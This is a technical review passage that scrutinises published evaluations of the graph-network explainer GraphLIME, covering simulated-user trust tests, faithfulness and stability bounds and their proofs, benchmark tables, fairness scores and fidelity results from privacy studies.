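The simulated user judged the five explainers by two different rules. For GraphLIME and LIME, the user distrusted a prediction only if removing the marked features in the explanation changed the output of an auxiliary linear model. For the other three, the user distrusted a prediction if the explanation contained any marked feature.

The second rule is much stricter. Because the marks are random, the probability that any given ten features are all unmarked is only $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%. A user who follows this rule and sees ten features will therefore distrust about 97% of predictions, whichever explainer supplied the list, even if it perfectly identified the ten most important features.

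The rules come from Ribeiro and colleagues, who applied the strict one to greedy and random explanations because those methods do not estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction. By that reasoning, the strict rule should also apply to GraphLIME, which has no surrogate that makes predictions and needed the auxiliary model to make them. GNNExplainer at least gives each feature a mask value, obtained by running the network on masked inputs. The 18-point gap between GraphLIME and GNNExplainer on Cora with GraphSAGE is therefore not a fair comparison of the two methods.

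#### Scores that do not fit the rule

The random procedure's score is too high for the rule as described. Random lists carry no information about which predictions are trustworthy, so a user who trusts 2.8% of all predictions also trusts about 2.8% of the trustworthy ones. Recall is then 2.8%. Even with perfect precision, the F1 score could be at most

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.028}{1 + 0.028} = 5.5\%$$

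but the reported score is 40.4%. With 25 features, the chance that all are unmarked falls to about 0.01%, and the score should be close to zero. The reported score is 36.0%. To reach 40.4%, the user would have to trust at least a quarter of the trustworthy predictions, which would require lists of fewer than four features.

One possible explanation is that the scores were computed for the untrustworthy predictions instead. A user who distrusts nearly everything would then score about 40% if a quarter of the predictions were untrustworthy. But that score would rise very slightly as the lists got longer, whereas the reported score on Cora with GAT fell from 37.1% to 17.9%.

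GNNExplainer's scores are also too high for lists of 10 features under the strict rule. If half of the predictions were trustworthy, the highest possible F1 score would be about 11%. A score of 77.6% is possible only if fewer than 5% of predictions were trustworthy, meaning that removing 30% of the words changed more than 95% of the labels. The greedy procedure's scores are easier to explain, because it stops as soon as the prediction changes and may list only one or two features. Its score on Cora with GraphSAGE barely changed as the limit rose from 10 features to 25, which is consistent with early stopping.

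Ribeiro and colleagues reported random scores much closer to what their rule implies. They marked 25% of the features, so random scores for ten features should be at most 10.7%, but theirs were between 14.2% and 14.8%. Reviews with fewer than ten different words could explain the difference.

#### Comparing GraphLIME with LIME

GraphLIME and LIME use the same rule, so their comparison is the fairest in the experiment. But the paper doesn't specify the type of linear model used as the auxiliary model, the data it was fitted to, or whether it was fitted in the same way for both methods. It also doesn't specify whether "removing" a feature means deleting it from the target node alone or from every node. This choice can change the results if the network uses the neighbours' words.

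The paper also gives no score for a user who trusts every prediction. Such a user has perfect recall, and precision equal to the share $t$ of predictions that are trustworthy, so the F1 score is $2t/(1+t)$. If 91% of predictions were trustworthy, this user would score 95.3% without reading any explanation, the same as GraphLIME's score on Cora with GraphSAGE. Huang and colleagues do not report $t$, but it could plausibly be high, because a network with many words and several neighbours to draw on may well predict the same label after losing 30% of the words.

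The lenient rule makes users more likely to trust every prediction when explanations are poor. If the listed features have little effect on the linear model, removing some of them rarely changes its output, so the user trusts the prediction. This could explain why LIME scored 89.3% here after doing no better than random at avoiding noise. Similarly, in the 2016 paper, the parzen method, which ranks words by the gradient of an approximation to the classifier, recovered few of the words that simple text classifiers used but scored between 81.7% and 94.3% on trust under the lenient rule.

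GraphLIME outperformed LIME on both datasets, with both networks and at every list length, which is consistent with better explanations. It would also have outperformed LIME if its auxiliary model changed its output less often and most predictions were trustworthy. Reporting precision and recall separately, along with t, would have distinguished these possibilities.

### Choosing between two networks

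In the third experiment, Huang and colleagues again added 10 noise features, this time marking them as untrustworthy. They trained pairs of GraphSAGE or GAT networks until both had training and test accuracy above 70% and their test accuracies differed by more than 5 percentage points. The simulated user saw explanations of B nodes for each network, counted the noise features in them, and chose the network with fewer.

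B ranged from 5 to 30. Since a real user would have time for only a few explanations, a procedure called Submodular Pick chose which nodes to show. Ribeiro and colleagues had designed it for LIME, to find a small set of explanations that covers the important features without repetition. With GraphLIME it starts from a table W, in which $W_{ij}$ is feature j's score in the explanation of node i, or 0 if the explanation does not include that feature. Each feature's overall importance, and the coverage of a set V of nodes, are

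$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}, \qquad s(V) = \sum_{j\,:\,W_{ij} > 0 \text{ for some } i \in V} I_j$$

so a feature counts once towards coverage, however many of the chosen explanations include it. Finding the best set of B nodes is NP-hard, so the procedure adds one node at a time, always the one that increases coverage most. This guarantees at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the best possible coverage.

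Suppose the explanation of paper 1 gives "mutation" a weight of 0.5 and "crossover" 0.25, paper 2's gives "mutation" 0.31, and paper 3's gives "kernel" 0.16. The importance of "mutation" is $\sqrt{0.5 + 0.31} = 0.9$, that of "crossover" is 0.5 and that of "kernel" is 0.4. Paper 1 comes first, with a coverage of 1.4. Paper 3 comes second, because paper 2's only word is already covered. Skipping repeated words suits GraphLIME, because its explanations of neighbouring papers are often nearly identical.

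Over 200 rounds, the simulated users chose the better network more often with GraphLIME than with LIME or GNNExplainer, which were only slightly better than a random choice. GraphLIME's accuracy also improved as B rose. Huang and colleagues left out the greedy and random explainers because of their results in the first two experiments.

This is the most informative of the three experiments because a method that ignored the network could not pass it. Both networks in a pair use the same graph, so GraphLIME builds the same feature tables for a given node, and its explanations can differ only if the networks' predictions differ. Success above chance shows that GraphLIME's selections respond to differences between networks.

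This result doesn't show that the worse network relied on the noise, because GraphLIME could list more noise features for that network even if both networks ignored them. When a network's predictions follow the real words less closely, the words explain less of those predictions, and GraphLIME is more likely to select noise features that match the predictions by chance.

The 2016 version made reliance on the noise much more likely. Ribeiro and colleagues had each artificial feature appear in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other in the training and validation data, but in 10% of both classes in the test data. A classifier that used these features would do well on the validation data and badly on the test data. They then chose pairs of random forests whose validation accuracies were within 0.1 points of each other and whose test accuracies differed by at least 5 points. The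 user could not identify the better classifier from validation accuracy, so had to use the explanations.

Huang and colleagues say they wanted to simulate misleading correlations too, but they do not describe any relation between their noise and the classes. They also did not match the networks on validation accuracy. The 5-point difference could come from ordinary variation in training, and a user with a few hundred labelled papers could find the better network by measuring accuracy. They do not explain what the simulated user did when the counts were equal, which could happen often if GraphLIME selects almost no noise, as in the first experiment.

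Li and colleagues repeated this test, comparing networks with 85–100% accuracy to networks with 65–75%. GraphLIME did worst of the explainers compared, and in some settings it was no better than a random choice. They attribute this to GraphLIME using only one kind of relation in graphs that have several, so the result is weak evidence about its performance on Cora or Pubmed.

### Tests missing from the 2020 paper

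The 2016 paper also tested faithfulness directly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most 10 words for any review, so they knew which words each prediction depended on. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. Huang and colleagues replaced this test with noise filtering, which checks only that an explainer leaves out some features the network presumably does not use. The 2016 test could be adapted to graphs by training a network on a few known words and checking whether GraphLIME finds them. This would be especially useful if some of those words mattered only when they occurred in neighbouring papers, because the formula suggests that GraphLIME can fail in that case.

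Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME with people. In one study, users recruited online compared the newsgroup classifier that relied on words like "Posting" with a version trained on cleaned data. Most users who saw explanations chose the cleaned version, which was less accurate than the original on the newsgroup test data (88.6% versus 94%) but more accurate on new web pages (69.0% versus 57.3%). In another study, 27 people with training in machine learning examined a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten trusted it before they saw the explanations, and three did afterwards.

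These results do not carry over to GraphLIME, because the users comparing text classifiers saw which class each word supported, and GraphLIME's scores don't include that information. A person needs it to decide whether "mutation" is a sensible reason for a label, though a simulated user who counts marked features does not.

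## Published bounds and benchmark scores for faithfulness and stability

Agarwal and colleagues tried to prove upper limits on how unfaithful, unstable or unfair an explanation of a graph network can be, and derived separate limits for GraphLIME. They then scored seven explainers and two random baselines on real datasets. The faithfulness limit holds after some corrections but is little help in judging whether GraphLIME picks the right features, and the proof of the stability limit fails. The scores are more informative, although many depend on how the tests hide features from the network.

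### Definitions and set-up

Each explanation becomes a mask of zeros and ones over the target's own features or links, so the neighbours keep all their features. In the experiments, a mask keeps the 25% that the explainer ranks highest. Unfaithfulness is the distance between the class probabilities on the full and masked inputs, averaged over the target and its perturbed copies. A score of 0 means that masking doesn't change the probabilities, and no score can exceed $\sqrt 2$.

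To measure instability, Agarwal and colleagues normalise the distance between the old and new explanations. For masks of zeros and ones, this distance is the share of positions where the two differ. For example, the masks (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) differ in two of four positions, so their distance is 0.5.

The two fairness measures concern a sensitive feature s, such as gender. For the first, counterfactual fairness, the explainer runs again after s has flipped in the target. The explanation should change if the prediction changes and stay the same if it doesn't. The second, group fairness, uses statistical parity, which is the gap between two groups in their share of positive predictions:

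$$SP = \big|\Pr(\hat y = 1 \mid s=0) - \Pr(\hat y = 1 \mid s=1)\big|$$

The group mismatch is the difference in SP between the full and masked inputs. An explanation should reproduce whatever bias the network has without adding any.

The definitions call for very small changes to the features, except for the flip in counterfactual fairness, but the experiments make large ones. Each feature has a 10% chance of receiving random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A paper in Cora contains about 18 of the 1,433 vocabulary words, each recorded as a 1. Its perturbed copy has noise of similar size in about 143 features, so it no longer resembles the original.

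### The faithfulness bound

For an explanation made of features, Agarwal and colleagues give the bound

$$\text{unfaithfulness} \;\le\; \gamma\,\frac{1+|\mathcal K|}{|\mathcal K|}\,\lVert(\mathbf 1-r)\circ x_u\rVert_2$$

where r is the mask, $x_u$ is the target's row of features, $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry and $|\mathcal K|$ is the number of copies. The last factor measures the size of the features that the explanation discards. The constant γ multiplies together the norms of the network's weight matrices and the steepest slopes of its nonlinear functions, so it is the same for every feature explanation of a given network.

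The bound therefore differs between explanations only in how much they discard. On Cora, the last factor is the square root of the number of words in the target paper that the explanation discards. If a paper has 18 words and the explanation keeps five, the factor is $\sqrt{13}$, or about 3.6.

Suppose a paper contains only the words "genetic" and "results", and the network uses only "genetic". An explanation that keeps "genetic" leaves the prediction unchanged, while one that keeps "results" removes the only word the prediction depends on. Both have the same bound because each discards one word, and the bound replaces the weight matrices with their norms, which don't show which words have the most weight. The bound also doesn't depend on anything specific to HSIC Lasso, so it applies equally to any other explainer that selects features.

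The proof also needs two corrections. In one step it replaces the sum of the sizes of the discarded features, taken over all copies, with the size of their sum. The triangle inequality runs the other way. If a discarded feature is 0 in the target and the noise makes it 1 in one copy and −1 in another, the sizes add up to 2, but the size of the sum is 0. The published bound would then allow no unfaithfulness at all, even if the network responds to the feature. Keeping the individual sizes gives a valid version:

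$$\text{unfaithfulness} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{|\mathcal K|}\sum_{u'\in\mathcal K}\lVert(\mathbf 1-r)\circ x_{u'}\rVert_2$$

The other correction is for networks with more than one layer. The proof covers a network with one message-passing layer and extends the result to deeper ones by multiplying the norms of the weights that each layer applies to the target's own numbers. In a two-layer network, however, information about the target's words also passes to its neighbours in the first layer and back in the second. The extended γ omits these routes, so it can be too small for the two- and three-layer networks in the experiments.

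On the German credit data, none of the measured scores exceeded the bounds. The ranking of the nine methods by bound agreed fairly well with their ranking by measured unfaithfulness (a rank correlation of 0.72). Part of this agreement may arise because explainers that select features have different constants from explainers that select links.

### The stability bound

The stability result for GraphLIME limits how far the score of feature k can move when noise η changes the feature's value in one node:

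$$|\beta_k' - \beta_k| \;\le\; \gamma_2\,\text{tr}\big((\mathbf 1^\top W^{-1}\mathbf 1)\,I - I\big), \qquad \gamma_2 = \text{tr}(R)\,\text{tr}\big((K^{(k)})^{-1}\big)$$

Here $R = L - \sum_{m\ne k}\beta_m K^{(m)}$ is the part of the table of predictions that the other features don't explain. Each entry of W is the factor by which the noise changes the similarity between two nodes. For the altered node i and another node j, that factor is $w = \exp(-\eta(x_{ik}-x_{jk})/\sigma_x^2)$.

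The proof drops the Lasso penalty and the rule against negative scores, then sets the derivative of the objective to zero. The derivative with respect to one coefficient is a single number, and the correct solution is

$$\beta_k = \frac{\text{tr}(K^{(k)}R)}{\lVert K^{(k)}\rVert_F^2}$$

With normalised tables, this is the earlier rule for a single coefficient, without $\rho$. The proof omits the trace and gets $\beta_k = R\,(K^{(k)})^{-1}$, which equates a single number with a matrix that has 250,000 entries for a neighbourhood of 500 papers.

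The inverse in that expression does not exist. Every row of a centred Gram matrix sums to zero, so multiplying the matrix by a column of ones gives zero, which means the matrix has no inverse. Agarwal and colleagues infer that the matrix is invertible from the ones on its diagonal, but only the uncentred matrix has those ones, and they don't guarantee an inverse. In the six-paper example, word D occurred in every paper, so its uncentred matrix consisted entirely of ones and had no inverse either.

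A later step requires W to be positive definite, which means that $b^\top W b$ is positive for every non-zero vector b. The proof considers two nodes, for which

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & w\\ w & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

and checks only b = (1, 1), which gives 2 + 2w. The vector (1, −1) gives 2 − 2w, which is negative whenever w is greater than 1. This happens whenever the noise moves one node's value towards the other's, so it is as common as the opposite case. The theorem that the proof cites also accepts a weaker condition, "almost positive definite", which concerns only vectors whose entries sum to zero. But (1, −1) is such a vector, so W fails that condition too.

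The failure affects the result itself. Take two nodes with values 0 and 1, one feature, a kernel width of 1 and noise of 0.1 on the first node. Then w is 1.105, and the trace in the bound is

$$2\left(\frac{2}{1+1.105} - 1\right) = -0.10$$

while $\gamma_2$, computed with uncentred tables, is positive. The bound would require the change in the score to be less than a negative number, which is impossible.

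The proof also keeps the collected nodes and their predictions fixed, so the bound doesn't cover cases where one new link replaces most of GraphLIME's data, as in the example of the much-cited survey. Agarwal and colleagues' definition of instability includes such rewired links.

A weaker statement does follow from the rule for a single coefficient. If the predictions and all the other scores stay the same, and every table is normalised, then

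$$|\beta_k' - \beta_k| \;\le\; \lVert \bar K^{(k)\prime} - \bar K^{(k)}\rVert_F\,\lVert R\rVert_F$$

because cutting off negative values cannot widen a difference. This says that a score moves little if the feature's table moves little. It does not say that a small amount of noise moves the table little, and for constant features that is false. Suppose a word is absent from all six papers, and the target is the only one that the network labels "Genetic Algorithms". The word's table is zero, and so is its score. Changing the word's value in the target from 0 to 0.001 makes the table proportional to that of a word found only in the target, and normalising removes the tiny factor in front. The word's NHSIC with the predictions jumps to 1, and its score can jump to 0.9. No bound that shrinks to zero along with the noise can hold for GraphLIME in general.

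Agarwal and colleagues also compared the published bound with measured changes in GraphLIME's scores on the German credit data, and found no violations. For a few nodes the bound exceeded the largest possible change and so was uninformative, but the median bound was about a tenth of that maximum. The formula therefore gave usable numbers on this one dataset, even though two nodes are enough to contradict the theorem.

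### The fairness bounds

For counterfactual fairness, Agarwal and colleagues reuse the stability proof with noise of 1 or −1, the change when a 0/1 feature flips. The proof omits the term $\eta^2$ because it assumes infinitesimal noise, and that assumption no longer holds. Suppose two customers both have the value 0 for gender and the kernel width is 1. Changing one customer's value to 1 lowers their similarity from 1 to 0.61, but the formula without $\eta^2$ leaves it at 1. If the other customer instead has the value 1, the formula gives a similarity of 1.65 after the same change, although a Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1.

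The bound on group fairness is sound, although its published proof is not. The proof takes two upper bounds on the same quantity and treats them as equal. There is a shorter route to the result. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the shares of positive predictions in the two groups on full inputs, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ the shares on masked inputs. Then

$$\big|\,|p_0-p_1| - |q_0-q_1|\,\big| \;\le\; |p_0-q_0| + |p_1-q_1|$$

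by the triangle inequality. An explanation that preserves the share of positive predictions in each group therefore preserves the gap between the groups. This holds for every explainer and implies nothing about how well GraphLIME does.

### Faithfulness scores

The experiments use GraphSAGE networks. Three of the datasets have sensitive features. German credit has 1,000 bank customers with 27 features each, and links customers with similar applications. Recidivism covers 18,876 defendants released on bail, and Credit defaulter covers 30,000 people with credit-card debts. The largest graph in the table below is ogbn-arxiv, which has 169,343 computer science papers, each with 128 features, in 40 categories.

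GraphLIME, the gradient method and Integrated Gradients all select features. The gradient method ranks features by how steeply the output responds to them, and Integrated Gradients averages these slopes between a blank input and the real one. GraphMASK and PGExplainer learn which links to keep. PGMExplainer, another surrogate method, fits a diagram of probabilistic dependencies between nodes. Lower scores are better.

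| Unfaithfulness | German credit | Recidivism | Credit defaulter | ogbn-arxiv | Cora | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME | 0.158 | 0.191 | 0.038 | 0.260 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Random features | 0.208 | 0.312 | 0.098 | 0.529 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Gradient | 0.185 | 0.233 | 0.092 | 0.528 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.199 | 0.308 | 0.147 | 0.528 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random links | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.431 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
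| GNNExplainer | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.430 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| GraphMASK | 0.034 | 0.053 | 0.012 | 0.586 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| PGExplainer | 0.074 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.338 | 0.112 | 0.094 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.131 | 0.128 | 0.283 | 0.413 | 0.016 | 0.045 |

GraphLIME beats random features and both gradient methods on every dataset in the table. Comparing these four methods is fairest because they all hide part of the target's features and leave its links unchanged. GraphLIME's gain over random features is 0.269 on ogbn-arxiv, 0.121 on Recidivism, 0.060 on Credit defaulter and 0.050 on German credit. On Cora and Pubmed the gain is 0.001, about the same as the standard error.

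The ogbn-arxiv result is the best evidence in these tests that the network uses the features GraphLIME selects. Keeping GraphLIME's 32 features changes the output half as much as keeping 32 random ones. Another useful baseline would be to keep the 32 features with the largest values in the target node, since the faithfulness bound suggests that an explainer can do well just by discarding small values.

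Comparisons between features and links are less meaningful because the two tests remove different things. On German credit, random links score 0.049 and GraphLIME, which selects features, scores 0.158. A customer in that dataset has about 44 links, so dropping three quarters of them still leaves about 11 neighbours. If those resemble the others, the summary that GraphSAGE computes from them hardly changes. Dropping three quarters of the customer's own features leaves about seven of 27.

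GNNExplainer's scores are almost identical to those of random links on the first four datasets in the table. Agarwal and colleagues write that random links have the lowest unfaithfulness on most datasets, but in their node-classification results this is true only for Recidivism. GraphLIME has the lowest score on all five graphs of academic papers.

### What masking tests can miss

On Cora, hiding most of a paper's words at random changes the class probabilities by only 0.002. A perfect selection could improve on that by at most 0.002, so the test barely separates good explainers from bad ones. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) did not test GraphLIME, but in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* they found a similar result on artificial graphs, where they knew which features were informative. The best feature explanation they tested was only 0.001 more faithful than a random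 one.

The test also can't detect GraphLIME's most serious kind of error, because it hides only the target's own features. In the earlier six-paper example, the network didn't use a paper's own words and based its prediction on whether the linked papers contained "mutation", but GraphLIME selected "population". Masking paper 3's own words doesn't change the network's prediction, whichever words the explanation keeps, so the wrong explanation gets a perfect unfaithfulness score of 0.

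The size of the mask also affects fidelity. A quarter of Cora's vocabulary is 358 words, and a typical paper contains 18. An explanation could include all 18 and 340 others, and masking the unperturbed paper would then change nothing. *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025) notes that high fidelity is also trivial for explanations made of nodes when they are large. In its tests, random explanations were about as faithful as GNNExplainer's, which averaged 18 nodes on Cora. Explanations from the method it introduced averaged two nodes on Cora.

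One remedy is to report only the improvement over chance at several sizes. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) does this for links, keeping the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and subtracting the score of a random ranking. Doing the same for GraphLIME with lists of 5 or 10 words would test explanations short enough for people to read.

Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022), in *BAGEL*, object to zero as a replacement value. A zero on Cora just means that a word is absent, but an age of zero describes no real bank customer, unless someone has rescaled the data so that zero is typical. The network's response to such an input may reflect how strange the input is. Their alternative replaces the discarded features with random values Z drawn from the dataset, and measures how often the predicted label survives:

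$$\text{fidelity} = \mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\mathbb{1}\big\{f(X) = f\big(X\odot M + Z\odot(\mathbf 1 - M)\big)\big\}\Big]$$

M is the mask, and X contains the features of all the nodes the network uses for the target, so a feature mask can also cover the neighbours. In the six-paper example, keeping "population" while randomising "mutation" everywhere would sometimes change the label and expose the mistake. A drawback of random values is that words drawn independently do not make a realistic paper. Rathee and colleagues left GraphLIME out of their benchmark, but later privacy research found that its fidelity was low when measured with this kind of noise.

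### Stability scores

| Instability | German credit | Recidivism | Credit defaulter | ogbn-arxiv | Cora | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME | 0.096 | 0.264 | 0.225 | 0.374 | 0.052 | 0.440 |
| Random features | 0.386 | 0.403 | 0.426 | 0.375 | 0.181 | 0.180 |
| Gradient | 0.222 | 0.285 | 0.333 | 0.359 | 0.154 | 0.139 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.226 | 0.140 | 0.372 | 0.894 | 0.855 |
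| GNNExplainer | 0.377 | 0.374 | 0.375 | 0.376 | 0.377 | 0.192 |
| GraphMASK | 0.270 | 0.251 | 0.036 | 0.125 | 0.600 | 0.742 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.183 | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.270 | 0.224 | 0.142 |

A simple calculation gives these numbers a scale. If two masks each keep a random quarter of the features, a given feature is in one mask and not the other with probability

$$2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.375$$

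GraphLIME's score of 0.374 on ogbn-arxiv means that its explanations of a paper and of a perturbed copy overlap, on average, no more than two random selections of features would. Yet the same explanations were the most faithful in the comparison. This is possible if many different sets of 32 features are enough to preserve the output. The perturbation is also large, so the correct explanation may have changed too.

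GraphLIME is the most stable method on the German credit dataset, with a score of 0.096. This fits how it works, because altering one customer changes only one row and column of each table, and customers in this dataset have many neighbours.

On Cora and Pubmed, a lower score does not necessarily mean a more stable explanation, because the methods evidently did not all produce masks that keep the stated 25% of features. Random features score 0.18 on both datasets, which is the value for masks that keep 10%. Integrated Gradients scores 0.894 on Cora, above the maximum of 0.5 for two masks that each keep 25%.

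GraphLIME's score of 0.052 on Cora corresponds to about 75 differing positions out of 1,433. Two lists of 37 words with no word in common would differ in 74 positions. If GraphLIME's masks contained only the words with positive scores, this apparently excellent score could come from short lists that don't overlap. Dividing the number of differences by the combined length of the two lists would remove the ambiguity.

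On Pubmed, GraphLIME scores 0.440, worse than random selection. Noise on constant features may contribute to this result. A word absent from the whole neighbourhood gets a table once noise gives it any value in the target, and all words altered this way have the same table. If the target's prediction differs from its neighbours', dozens of these meaningless words can become candidates for the list.

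Rathee and colleagues object more generally that there is no principled way to choose the perturbations. Random changes may alter part of the explanation even when the predicted label stays the same. If noise removes "mutation" from a paper that the network still labels "Genetic Algorithms" because of "crossover", a faithful explanation should change. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues tightened the test by also requiring the network's outputs or internal numbers to stay nearly the same. This excludes cases where the label stays the same but its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

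### Fairness scores

The sensitive features are gender in German credit, race in Recidivism and age in Credit defaulter. Each cell below gives the scores for these three datasets in that order, and lower scores are better.

| | Counterfactual mismatch | Group mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME | 0.063, 0.072, 0.063 | 0.114, 0.107, 0.018 |
| Random features | 0.387, 0.403, 0.424 | 0.165, 0.144, 0.045 |
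| Random links | 0.375, 0.376, 0.376 | 0.061, 0.046, 0.017 |
| GraphMASK | 0.006, 0.013, 0.004 | 0.046, 0.060, 0.010 |

GraphLIME ranks second to GraphMASK on counterfactual mismatch in all three datasets. The score is the distance between the explanations before and after flipping an attribute such as a customer's gender, regardless of whether the prediction changes. An explainer that always returned the same list would therefore score a perfect 0, even for a network that refused loans to women. By the definition of counterfactual mismatch, its explanation should change when flipping the customer's gender changes the decision.

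GraphLIME's low counterfactual mismatch score is weak evidence of fairness. With 44 neighbours, a customer's own row and column make up 89 of the 2,025 entries in each table, or 4%. Apart from any effect on the predictions, flipping the customer's gender changes little outside that row and column, so the explanation will usually stay much the same whether or not the network discriminates. Counterfactual mismatch and instability have a 0.85 correlation across methods and datasets, which suggests they largely measure the same thing.

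On group mismatch, GraphLIME does better than random features but no better than random links. This measure has a correlation of 0.87 with unfaithfulness. It computes statistical parity over the target and its perturbed copies, so the groups it compares are altered versions of one person. A low mismatch therefore does not show that explanations reveal how the network treats men and women in the data.

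Popoola and Sheppard write that the fairness of GraphLIME's explanations "has not been systematically studied". Agarwal and colleagues' results are an exception if any measurement counts as systematic study, but they don't show whether explanations are equally faithful for people in different groups, a question Popoola and Sheppard consider central. A first step would be to compare the average unfaithfulness for men and for women on the German credit dataset.

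### Other comparisons that include GraphLIME

Two of the main benchmarks for graph explainers do not include GraphLIME. Rathee and colleagues compared nine methods, and Agarwal, Queen and colleagues compared eight. PGMExplainer was the only surrogate method in each.

*GraphSVX* included GraphLIME in the noise test whose assumptions came up earlier. The paper added 287 random words to Cora and 100 random features to Pubmed, then counted how many appeared in the explanations of 50 test papers. The GraphSVX method selected almost none, generally fewer than GraphLIME and the other baselines. The results are density curves without exact counts, so the size of GraphLIME's disadvantage is unclear.

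Pubmed is a harder test for GraphLIME than Cora. Most of Cora's noise words are too rare to vary within a small neighbourhood, but each Pubmed noise feature is non-zero in 10% of papers, so 88% of these features vary within a neighbourhood of 20 papers.

*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) used GraphLIME as a baseline for a different task, graph classification, in which the network gives one label to a whole graph, such as a molecule. The paper's score is Fidelity+ minus Fidelity−, averaged over several explanation sizes, so higher is better. GraphLIME's scores on ten datasets ranged from −5.0 to 47.3 with one type of network and from −10.8 to 38.9 with another, and were negative on four datasets in each case.

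A negative score means that keeping only the selected parts changed the prediction more than removing them did. This can happen even with a reasonable selection if the explanation is small, because keeping only the explanation then deletes most of the molecule. GraphLIME was also not designed for this task. It learns from a network's separate predictions for neighbouring nodes, and a network that labels whole graphs makes no such predictions.

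## What privacy studies found in the explanations

Feature explanations can reveal links in a private graph. For example, one department of a company might hold data on users' behaviour, while another holds a confidential record of which users interact. The second department could train a graph neural network on both and send the first its predictions and explanations. The explanations contain only features that the first department already has, but if users who interact tend to get similar explanations, the first department can infer some of the links by comparing them. Olatunji and Funke (2022) start from a case like this in *Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations* and test several explainers, including GraphLIME.

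To interpret their results, the researchers also measured how faithful each explainer was, and GraphLIME did badly. Their comparison of explanations for linked nodes is also relevant to the quality of the explanations, because linked papers share most of the data GraphLIME uses.

### Fidelity under random replacement

Olatunji and Funke measured faithfulness with RDT-Fidelity, which Rathee and colleagues also use. This score is the share of runs in which the predicted label stays the same when random values replace the unselected features of every node the network uses.

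Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021) introduced this measure in *Zorro* and named it after rate-distortion theory, which studies how far a sender can compress a message before the receiver loses too much of it. They chose random values because zeros can make an empty explanation look perfect. In their example, a network gives a node the label 1 if the features of the node and its neighbours add up to 0 or more. Replacing every feature with 0 gives a sum of 0, so a node labelled 1 keeps its label even though the explanation is empty.

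An explanation that keeps every feature has perfect fidelity, so Olatunji and Funke also measured how concentrated the scores are. They divide each feature's score by the total to get its share $p_k$, and compute the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

If m features have equal scores, the entropy is $\ln m$, so $e^H$ converts an entropy into the equivalent number of equally scored features. In the earlier six-paper example without word A, the two positive scores were 0.4 and 0.01. Their entropy is 0.11, equivalent to 1.1 features, because the second score is much smaller than the first.

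The network was a two-layer graph convolutional network. Besides Cora, the datasets included Bitcoin-Alpha, which has 3,783 trading accounts with eight features each. For Bitcoin-Alpha, the network predicts whether an account is trustworthy.

| Explainer | Cora: fidelity | Cora: entropy | Cora: equivalent features | Bitcoin: fidelity | Bitcoin: entropy | Bitcoin: equivalent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
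| GraphLIME | 0.19 | 0.88 | 2.4 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| Gradient | 0.23 | 3.99 | 54 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.74 | 7.27 | about 1,430 | 0.90 | 2.05 | 7.8 |
| Zorro | 0.89 | 1.83 | 6.2 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 1.4 |

GNNExplainer's entropy on Cora is $\ln 1{,}433$, the maximum, so its mask gives every word in the vocabulary nearly the same weight. Despite its fidelity of 0.74, the mask therefore doesn't help a reader see which words mattered. Funke and colleagues proposed both RDT-Fidelity and the explainer Zorro, which adds features one at a time to raise that measure, so its high score is expected. Zorro's result still shows that about six words can be enough to preserve a predicted label on Cora.

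GraphLIME's 0.19 is close to what an empty list would score. Let $s_c$ be the share of nodes with predicted label c, and $q_c$ the share of random inputs that the network puts in class c. If the network responds to random inputs in the same way at every node, an empty list has a fidelity of

$$\sum_c s_c\, q_c$$

If the C labels are equally common, this equals 1/C for any values of $q_c$, which is 0.14 for Cora's seven classes, 0.17 for the six classes of CiteSeer (another citation graph) and 0.33 for Pubmed's three. GraphLIME scored 0.19, 0.18 and 0.38 respectively. Real classes are not equally common, so the true baselines will differ somewhat.

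The score of 0.82 on Bitcoin may be no more informative, although it is much higher. If the network labels 90% of accounts trustworthy, and does the same for 90% of random inputs, an empty list scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Olatunji and Funke do not report the score of an empty or random list, which would have settled the question.

### Length and choice of words

HSIC Lasso, which GraphLIME uses to select features, tends to return a very small set when it selects them for a whole dataset. Olatunji and Funke argue that when GraphLIME applies it to a single node, the list is too short to be faithful to the network or to carry information about the neighbourhood.

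Random replacement puts short lists of selected words at a disadvantage. A neighbourhood of 20 Cora papers contains about 360 word occurrences. If the random values follow the words' real frequencies, each run adds about 360 random occurrences, while two selected words that each occur in half of the papers contribute only 20 real ones.

But length can't fully explain GraphLIME's shortfall. Gradient explanations were equivalent to 54 words on Cora and scored 0.23, while Zorro's six words scored 0.89, so it matters a great deal which words an explainer picks. Cutting Zorro's lists to two or three words and testing them again would show how much of the shortfall comes from length. GraphLIME's kernel doesn't seem to help. GraphLIME can detect nonlinear relations in CoraML, a version of Cora with 300 features that take many values, but it scored 0.20 there.

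The deduction for overlap probably contributes to the low fidelity. For example, the network might assign a paper to "Genetic Algorithms" only if it contains both "genetic" and "algorithm", and the two words might always occur together in the neighbourhood. HSIC Lasso then needs only one of them to account for the predictions. If it lists only "genetic", and "algorithm" occurs in 10% of the random inputs, the network predicts the same label in 10% of runs. The network does use "genetic", so low fidelity shows that a list is insufficient, but not whether the words on it are wrong.

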